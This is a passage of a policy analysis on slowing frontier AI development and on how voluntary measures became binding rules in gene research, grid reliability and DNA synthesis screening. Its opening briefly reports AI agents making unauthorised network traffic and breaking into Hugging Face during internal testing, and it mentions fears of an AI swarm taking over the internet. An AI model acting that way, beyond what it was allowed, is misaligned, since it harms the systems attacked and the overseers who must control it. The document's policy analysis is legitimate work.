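Delaying release does not prevent harm that a model causes during internal training and tests, as in the break-in at Hugging Face. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) cites a UN panel's finding that OpenAI's engineers noticed some of the agents' unauthorised traffic in May but understood its significance only after an audit in July. The government was reviewing GPT-5.6 between those dates, and a version of that model powered some of the agents.

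The breach led some AI developers to consider slowing research. On 28 July, a week after OpenAI disclosed the breach, AI company employees published a statement, "Pacing the Frontier". More than 1,200 of them, including Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, asked the US government to help build the tools needed to slow AI development if that ever becomes necessary, according to Fortune (2026).

In September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) went further and argued that companies must slow down now. Amodei's first reason was that AI systems had begun to speed up the development of their own successors, so progress could outrun people's ability to understand and control the models. He also feared that a swarm like the one that attacked Hugging Face, but more capable, could take over the entire internet within 6 to 12 months, the prediction that Ciaran Martin called not credible.

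Amodei doesn't want developers to stop training models. He wants them to take long enough to make each model safe, and proposes three steps:

- Each company gives outside evaluators permanent access like that of an employee, so that they can check its training and safety practices.
- Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the speed of progress, with government support where competition law would otherwise get in the way.
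- Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as anyone can verify compliance.

Anthropic committed to the first step immediately, and Altman said OpenAI would do the same. Amodei thinks that an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of ability would greatly reduce the risk. He rejects the comparison with the 2023 calls for a pause, because the models of that time were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about controlling today's.

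Amodei's November essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), outlines a law with five elements. Three are risk assessments, testing with audits, and embedded evaluators. The other two would limit the speed of development by preventing AI from fully taking over its own improvement and by pacing the frontier as a whole.

Musk also endorsed the September essay, but said that research was unlikely to slow and that companies could instead withhold new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Withholding them would give defenders time to patch, but would not have prevented the break-in at Hugging Face.

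### Four ways to pace a company

The AI Futures Project, a research group that forecasts AI development, has suggested four more specific options. Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, sets them out in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) and considers what an inspector would have to observe to enforce them.

| Option | Example | What an inspector must observe |
|---|---|---|
| Pause improvements for a time | All computing power serves customers | That none of it trains or improves models |
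| Reserve computing power for other uses | 70% for customers, 25% for published safety research | How the company uses its computing power |
| Do AI research with older models | Nine months behind the newest | Which model the researchers use |
| Cap the risk | 1% existential risk per company per month | The risk itself, as outside assessors judge it |

The second option would leave at most 5% of a company's computing power for making models more capable. The risk cap targets the danger most directly, but it is by far the hardest to measure. It also allows more risk than it seems to, because monthly risk accumulates. If the risk is h per month for t months, the chance of a catastrophe is 1 − e^(−ht). One company at the 1% cap for 30 months would have a 26% chance of causing a catastrophe. With three such companies, the chance that at least one would cause a catastrophe is 59% if their risks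 are independent.

Gan models whether a regulator can cap the risk of losing control of AI without letting a foreign rival take the lead. In the model, a company divides its computing power between customers, safety research and research that makes AI more capable. At full speed, the company takes 18 months to go from AI that automates all software engineering to AI that outperforms top experts at nearly everything, with a 75% chance of irreversibly losing control of AI. These figures are the AI Futures Project's judgements, not measurements. The regulator can delay the company by up to 12 months before the rival catches up, so the company has 30 months in all.

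To stay under Gan's cap, the company must make its final model about 57 times safer, which means halving the risk 5.8 times. If it puts all its computing power into safety research, each halving takes about 2.9 months and the whole task takes 17.2 months, or 57% of the 30 months available. If safety research is less than 57% as productive as assumed, no policy can meet both the cap and the deadline.

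Under the policy that Gan studies most closely, the company spends all its computing power on safety research for a time, then carries out the development it would have done at full speed. This works because its computing power keeps doubling every six months. After a year's wait it has four times as much, so development that would have taken half of its computing power takes only an eighth, leaving more for safety. In one version, the risk falls from 75% to 8%, while customers receive nothing for the first two years and lose 13% of the value they would have received over five.

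The exact percentages deserve little trust because nobody has measured how productive safety research is. Gan's more useful point is that a pause would stop the danger from building stronger models but not the danger from models already in use. Criminals could keep using the models they have. Defenders would gain only if they used the time to patch software, and in the first weeks of Glasswing, open-source maintainers could not keep up with the reports they already had. Paying more people to fix software would make any slowdown more valuable.

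### Competitors, China and open-weight models

A company that slows down alone may lose customers and its place at the frontier. All the companies might prefer a slower race, but each does better by keeping its pace, whatever the others do. Rosenbacke and colleagues conclude that a company can slow only itself. Embedded evaluators would help by letting competitors check that a company is keeping its promise to slow down. An agreement would still need government support, and Trump has shown little interest. He said of Amodei's warnings that "whoever wins with AI wins", according to TheWrap's *Inside Anthropic and OpenAI's Move to Slow AI*.

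Amodei's critics also question his motives. Carolina Milanesi, an analyst at Creative Strategies, told TheWrap that investors in Anthropic's planned share offering are paying for its reputation for safety, which an essay like his reinforces. Anthropic's financial interest is a good reason to want outside evaluators, but it doesn't justify dismissing his argument, since a slowdown would restrain Anthropic as well.

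The objection that China would catch up is harder to answer. Castro estimated in June that China was three to six months behind and would have the same technology within months whatever the United States did. The AI Futures Project puts the United States' lead at four to eight months. On that estimate, if the United States halved its pace of development and China maintained its own, China would catch up in 8 to 16 months.

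That calculation assumes that China would keep its present speed without a leader to follow. The AI Futures Project thinks China would take about a year to catch up even if American frontier development stopped completely, which is longer than the lead. If so, the United States could delay somewhat without losing its lead, but not for the two years that Amodei hopes for unless China also slows down. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*, he wants to protect the lead with tighter controls on chips and chipmaking equipment, stronger safeguards against model theft, and measures against unauthorised training on models' outputs.

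An agreement with China would be better still, and there is a precedent for verifying compliance. In 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to let each other's inspectors onto their missile sites. Simon Mattias Koser, a co-founder of the AI startup Tzafon, points out in R&D World that the largest AI systems need data centres that are hard to hide and can draw a gigawatt or more. But counting data centres doesn't show how much training methods have improved. Amodei himself considers the more ambitious kinds of global agreement unlikely. So far, the United States and China have set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents.

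If the leading companies paused for six months while open-weight developers continued, open-weight models would close most or all of the four- to seven-month lag that defenders rely on. Attackers and defenders would then have equally good models, though weaker ones than without the pause, and defenders would have had six more months to patch.

How much a slowdown would help defenders depends on how open-weight developers make progress. Developers who train their models on the outputs of closed ones would slow down along with the leaders, but those who rely on their own research would keep advancing and get closer to the frontier. Before committing to a long slowdown, a government could test this with a short one, then ask AISI or CAISI to measure again how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones.

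## What happened when other fields began with voluntary measures

People who want governments to watch and learn before regulating AI usually expect voluntary measures to lead to rules later. This happened in three other fields, but at very different speeds. Genetic engineering went from a voluntary pause to binding guidelines in two years. Suppliers of made-to-order DNA got voluntary guidance in 2010, and a binding policy will not fully take effect until 2027. The US electricity grid ran on voluntary standards for 39 years before they became mandatory.

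### The pause on recombinant DNA

In the early 1970s, biologists learned to make recombinant DNA by joining DNA from different organisms. Some planned to put genes from tumour viruses into a bacterium that lives in the human gut. In July 1974 a group led by Paul Berg of Stanford University called for an international moratorium, as The Scientist's *Reconsidering Asilomar* recounts. The group also proposed a conference early the next year, so researchers knew roughly how long they would have to wait. Nobody could punish those who broke the moratorium, but researchers largely observed it.

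About 140 people, most of them biologists, met at Asilomar in California in February 1975. They agreed to let most experiments resume under precautions that matched the estimated risk. For riskier work, researchers would need sealed laboratories and weakened bacteria that could not survive outside them.

The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds most academic biology, had set up an advisory committee the previous October. The committee met as soon as the conference ended. In June 1976 the NIH director issued rules that contained many of the Asilomar principles, according to Xconomy's *Amid Gene Editing Worry, A Return To Biotech’s 1st “Asilomar Moment”* (2015). The rules applied only to government-funded research. Congress considered bills in 1977 and 1978 to extend them to private companies, but passed none.

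The pause produced little new information about the danger because the relevant experiments had stopped. Most of the evidence came after the guidelines took effect. Fredrickson, the NIH director at the time, describes one government experiment in his memoir. Researchers put the DNA of a mouse virus into bacteria and gave the bacteria to mice. The bacteria were far less infectious than the virus itself. NIH relaxed the guidelines over the following years as laboratories gained experience and the feared dangers did not appear. The guidelines still exist, and in 2013 NIH added synthetic DNA to their title.

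In 1975 Senator Edward Kennedy complained that the scientists at Asilomar had made public policy in private. Grace, who studied the conference, describes the group that designed the safety guidelines as mostly scientists. The scientists also had interests of their own. Stanford had filed for a patent on the basic technique in November 1974, during the moratorium, and Berg knew of the effort. An essay carried by the Center for Genetics and Society warns that treating Asilomar as a model may win the public's acquiescence without giving the public a say. *Self-Regulation of Science*, by contrast, credits the scientists with four decades of successful self-regulation.

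The scientists' technical judgement held up well, but that does not answer Kennedy's objection. Biologists could estimate whether a bacterium would escape, but they had no special authority to decide how much risk their neighbours should bear. Those neighbours soon demanded a say. On the day NIH issued the guidelines, the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, debated a ban that would have covered both Harvard and MIT. The council then appointed a board of local residents, who studied the subject for several months and recommended allowing the research with some extra safeguards. In February 1977 the city made the NIH guidelines binding on everyone within its limits. Involving the public therefore took less than a year, and it brought local companies under rules that Congress had not extended to them.

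An AI regulator could not copy NIH's method directly, because the leading developers fund their models through investment and sales and don't need research grants. NIH could also start with strict rules and relax them as the evidence came in, whereas the hacking ability AISI measures in AI models has repeatedly exceeded its forecasts. Officials could raise the FRONTIER Act's computing threshold but not lower it, which would suit a danger that turned out smaller than people had feared.

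### Voluntary standards for the electricity grid

Electricity companies share a grid, so one company's mistake can cut off its neighbours' customers. In November 1965 a blackout left about 30 million people in the north-eastern United States and Canada without power. In response, the industry founded the body now called the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) three years later to write standards, which remained voluntary until well after the next major blackout.

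On 14 August 2003, power lines in Ohio sagged into overgrown trees while a software fault silenced the alarms in the local company's control room. The failure spread, and about 50 million people lost power. American and Canadian investigators found that companies had broken several of NERC's standards, and they recommended making the standards mandatory, as a government advisory panel had in 1998. The industry had learned a great deal about how to run a grid during the decades of voluntary standards, but NERC had no power to fine a company that ignored those lessons.

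Congress passed the necessary law in August 2005. It put a certified industry body in charge of drafting standards, under the supervision of the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC). The process has several steps:

1. A team of specialists, mostly from the industry, drafts a standard.
2. NERC publishes the draft for comment, and the companies and other interested groups vote on it. It needs a two-thirds majority, weighted so that no one kind of company can dominate.
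3. NERC's board adopts the standard and submits it to FERC. No standard can take effect without FERC's approval, as FERC (2007) explains.
4. FERC approves the standard or sends it back. It cannot rewrite the text, but it can order NERC to produce a standard on a particular subject.
5. NERC enforces the approved standard under FERC's oversight, and FERC can also enforce it directly.

The law gave FERC 180 days to write the rule that set up this system, the same time the FRONTIER Act would give the Commerce Department. FERC issued the rule on 3 February 2006, one day before the deadline. It could do so because the rule only had to settle how to choose and supervise the standards body. NERC already existed and had standards. FERC certified NERC as that body in July 2006, according to FMLink's *FERC approves 83 NERC reliability standards* (2007).

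In *Mandatory Reliability Standards for the Bulk-Power System* (March 2007), FERC approved 83 of the 107 standards that NERC had submitted, but told NERC to make significant improvements to 56 of those 83. FERC had admitted in its proposal, *Electric utilities (Federal Power Act)*, that "much work remains to be done", but thought it better to have enforceable standards by June 2007. The approved standards took effect on 18 June, 46 months after the blackout.

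This is the best evidence in the three cases that voluntary measures can speed up a binding rule. FERC could make most of the existing text enforceable and correct it afterwards because companies had been working with similar rules for years. The Commerce Department would have no comparable standards for testing frontier models. If the companies that signed the September 2026 accord published any standards they agreed on, a regulator could later do what FERC did.

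### How long the grid's cyber standards take to change

The grid's cybersecurity standards are a less encouraging example. In July 2007, FERC proposed to approve the first set and asked NERC for changes, according to FERC's *Electric Reliability*. FERC approved the set in January 2008. These standards let each company decide which of its equipment was critical and therefore needed protection. When NERC surveyed the companies, fewer than a third reported having any critical assets. A version that sorted equipment by fixed criteria became binding only in July 2016, eight and a half years after FERC approved the first set. The EU's code of practice for AI has a similar weakness, since each developer defines its own levels of risk.

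Adding a single standard also takes years. In July 2016, FERC ordered NERC to write a standard on the security of equipment and software that companies buy from suppliers. FERC approved the standard 27 months later, in October 2018, and companies had to comply from October 2020. At current rates, the length of cyber tasks that AI models can complete grows 23- to 108-fold in 27 months.

A grid regulator can tolerate this better than an AI regulator could, because a transformer may stay in service for forty years. Electricity companies also can't move abroad, and state regulators generally let them recover the cost of compliance from customers. An AI developer has to pay for compliance while competing with foreign rivals that may not face the same rule. If the law gave developers a vote on standards, they would have a strong reason to reject a strict one.

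### Screening orders for made-to-order DNA

Laboratories can order DNA by sending a sequence to a supplier, which makes the molecule and posts it. In 2002, researchers in New York built a working poliovirus from DNA ordered this way. Several suppliers began to check orders against lists of dangerous organisms and to ask who their customers were. *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) traces what the government did next.

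In December 2006 a federal advisory board recommended mandatory common standards and tying federal research money to the use of suppliers that complied. Officials chose voluntary guidance instead because they thought it would be easier to update as the science changed and would not need a regulatory staff. The Department of Health and Human Services issued the guidance in October 2010 and promised to review it regularly, but did not replace it until October 2023. Changing an ordinary regulation would hardly have taken longer than those 13 years, so guidance is flexible only if somebody has the time and the duty to revise it.

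The voluntary years did produce useful information. A review in 2015 found that most suppliers complied, and when the department asked for comments in 2020, people had a decade of experience to draw on:

- The 2010 guidance had focused on dangerous stretches of at least 200 nucleotides, the units that make up DNA. Most commenters wanted suppliers to look for stretches of 40 to 50.
- DNA had become much cheaper but the experts who investigate suspicious orders had not, so screening took a growing share of suppliers' costs.
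- Suppliers applied the guidance inconsistently because the government had not provided a list of dangerous sequences.

The 2023 guidance lowered the figure to 50 nucleotides. But the government had collected most of this knowledge in two rounds of comments, in 2009 and 2020. There was no regular reporting between them, so a company that noticed a problem in 2012 had no obvious way to get the guidance changed.

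Voluntary screening was also uneven. In a 2024 test, 36 of 38 suppliers were willing to provide disguised DNA from which a skilled person could have reconstructed the 1918 influenza virus. The suppliers' trade body called the test misleading, because the companies knew the orders were associated with well-known laboratories at MIT. That is a reasonable objection to the figure, but it doesn't show that the suppliers would have caught the same order from a stranger.

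Suppliers also have a commercial reason to want rules. Gammack, who heads a company that screens its orders, calls the present arrangement "largely an honor system" in *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System*. Screening costs money and delays sales, so a competitor that skips it may win the order. In June 2026, suppliers joined scientists and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI in asking Congress for mandatory screening, according to FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026). The AI companies' signatures are weaker evidence of conviction than the suppliers', because the suppliers would have to do the screening.

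### From guidance to a condition of funding

President Biden's AI order of October 2023 used the method the advisory board had suggested in 2006. The White House published a framework in April 2024 and revised it that September after further comments. From 26 April 2025, federally funded researchers would have to buy DNA only from suppliers that declared they followed the framework. A second stage, planned for October 2026, would have extended screening to more kinds of dangerous sequences, according to *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs*.

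This arrangement lasted nine days. President Trump had already cancelled Biden's order in January 2025, before officials had produced the tests meant to show whether suppliers complied. On 5 May he told the White House science office to revise or replace the framework within 90 days, but the replacement came 15 months late.

Meanwhile, it was unclear which rules applied. Epstein and colleagues write that Trump's order rescinded the framework, while *Biosecurity in the age of synthetic nucleic acids* treats it as remaining in place until its revision. Epstein and colleagues also found that researchers disagreed about whether the 2023 guidance still stood. As late as October 2026, *New DNA Screening Standard Has No Clear Playbook* (Ram, 2026) warned suppliers that the second stage would begin on the 13th, although the promised guidance had not appeared. A binding rule that a president can replace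 may give companies less certainty than the voluntary guidance it was meant to improve on.

The White House issued the new DNA screening policy on 5 November 2026, and it will take full effect in October 2027. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* (2026) explains that researchers with federal life-science funding must buy synthetic DNA, and the benchtop machines that make it, from certified suppliers. Those suppliers must check every order of 50 or more nucleotides with software that NIST, the US standards agency, has verified. NIST will test suppliers rather than rely on their assurances. Researchers who break the rules could lose federal funding for up to five years.

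The policy fixes two weaknesses of the voluntary measures. NIST will maintain the list of dangerous sequences that suppliers had asked for, and independent tests will replace suppliers' own declarations. But NIST's duties are "subject to the availability of funding". Drew Endy of Stanford University welcomes the policy as real progress but doubts that the money will arrive (王, 2026, *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*).

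The funding condition also limits the policy's reach. *Biosecurity in the age of synthetic nucleic acids* estimates that about three-quarters of US customers for synthetic DNA have federal funding. A criminal would more likely be in the remaining quarter. Suppliers that serve both groups may screen everyone, but a supplier with only private customers has little reason to pay for screening. Closing this gap requires a statute. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Mehta and Hopkins, 2026) reports that in January 2026 Senators Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar introduced the first bipartisan bill to close it. NTI now hopes for a law early in the next Congress. It wants the Commerce Department to write the rules within a year and review them every two years.

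A day after the policy came out, Monrad, Schmitt and Alexanian (2026) wrote in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* that AI agents may have made many current screening methods inadequate. They work for a foundation that funds such screening and has good reason to celebrate the policy, so their warning deserves attention. The White House has to review the policy only every four years, so NIST's control of the list and the tests matters more than the review date. NIST could update both between reviews if it has the staff.

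### When voluntary measures led to working rules

Four conditions might explain why one field took two years and the others took decades: a fixed end to the voluntary period, a way to make people comply, a body that could learn and revise the rules, and a disaster.

| | Recombinant DNA | Electricity grid | DNA screening |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planned end to the voluntary period | Roughly, the 1975 conference | None | None |
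| Means of compulsion | Research grants | Fines under a 2005 law | Research grants |
| Body that could learn and revise | NIH, from the start | NERC, but without power over companies until 2007 | No steady one until NIST's role in 2026 |
| Disaster | None | Blackout of 2003 | None |
| From voluntary measure to binding rule in full force | 2 years | 39 years | 17 years |

Three cases can't show how much each condition matters, but they do show that a disaster is neither necessary nor sufficient for binding rules. Both DNA cases produced binding rules without one. The 1965 blackout led to a voluntary body, and even after the 2003 blackout Congress took two years to act. The response to the AI break-ins of summer 2026 has so far resembled the response in 1965, with a voluntary accord in September and no federal statute.

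An end date seems to help because it forces people to make a decision. The biologists had stopped work they badly wanted to resume, so they had more to lose by waiting than by agreeing on precautions. The grid companies and DNA suppliers could carry on as usual while officials thought about rules. Most voluntary AI schemes resemble these last two cases, because developers can keep training and selling models while the scheme lasts. An expiry date would not create the same pressure unless something the companies value, such as protection from lawsuits or a government contract, expired with the scheme.

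NIH could act so quickly because a funder can make people comply without a new law. For AI, the nearest equivalent is government purchasing. The federal government could buy only from developers that submit to outside tests. This would reach the big American developers, but not one that publishes its model for free and sells nothing to the government.

Having a body that can learn may be the condition that AI regulation could meet soonest. CAISI and AISI already test new models within days or weeks, and they do so far more often than anyone reviewed the DNA guidance. NIH had the advantage that it could both gather evidence and change the guidelines. CAISI can gather evidence but cannot write binding rules.

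The cases differ from AI most in what a regulator can still control after a product spreads. Mehta and Hopkins estimate that US buyers account for 30% to 40% of the world's purchases of synthetic DNA, so a foreign supplier that wants those customers has to follow American rules. That works because somebody has to make and ship each order, whereas anyone can copy a published AI model without placing an order. The closest parallel in the DNA case is the benchtop machines that laboratories already own, though unlike a published model, those can be bought back. 王 reports that the November policy applies only to new machines and encourages manufacturers to buy back or exchange the old ones without requiring them to.
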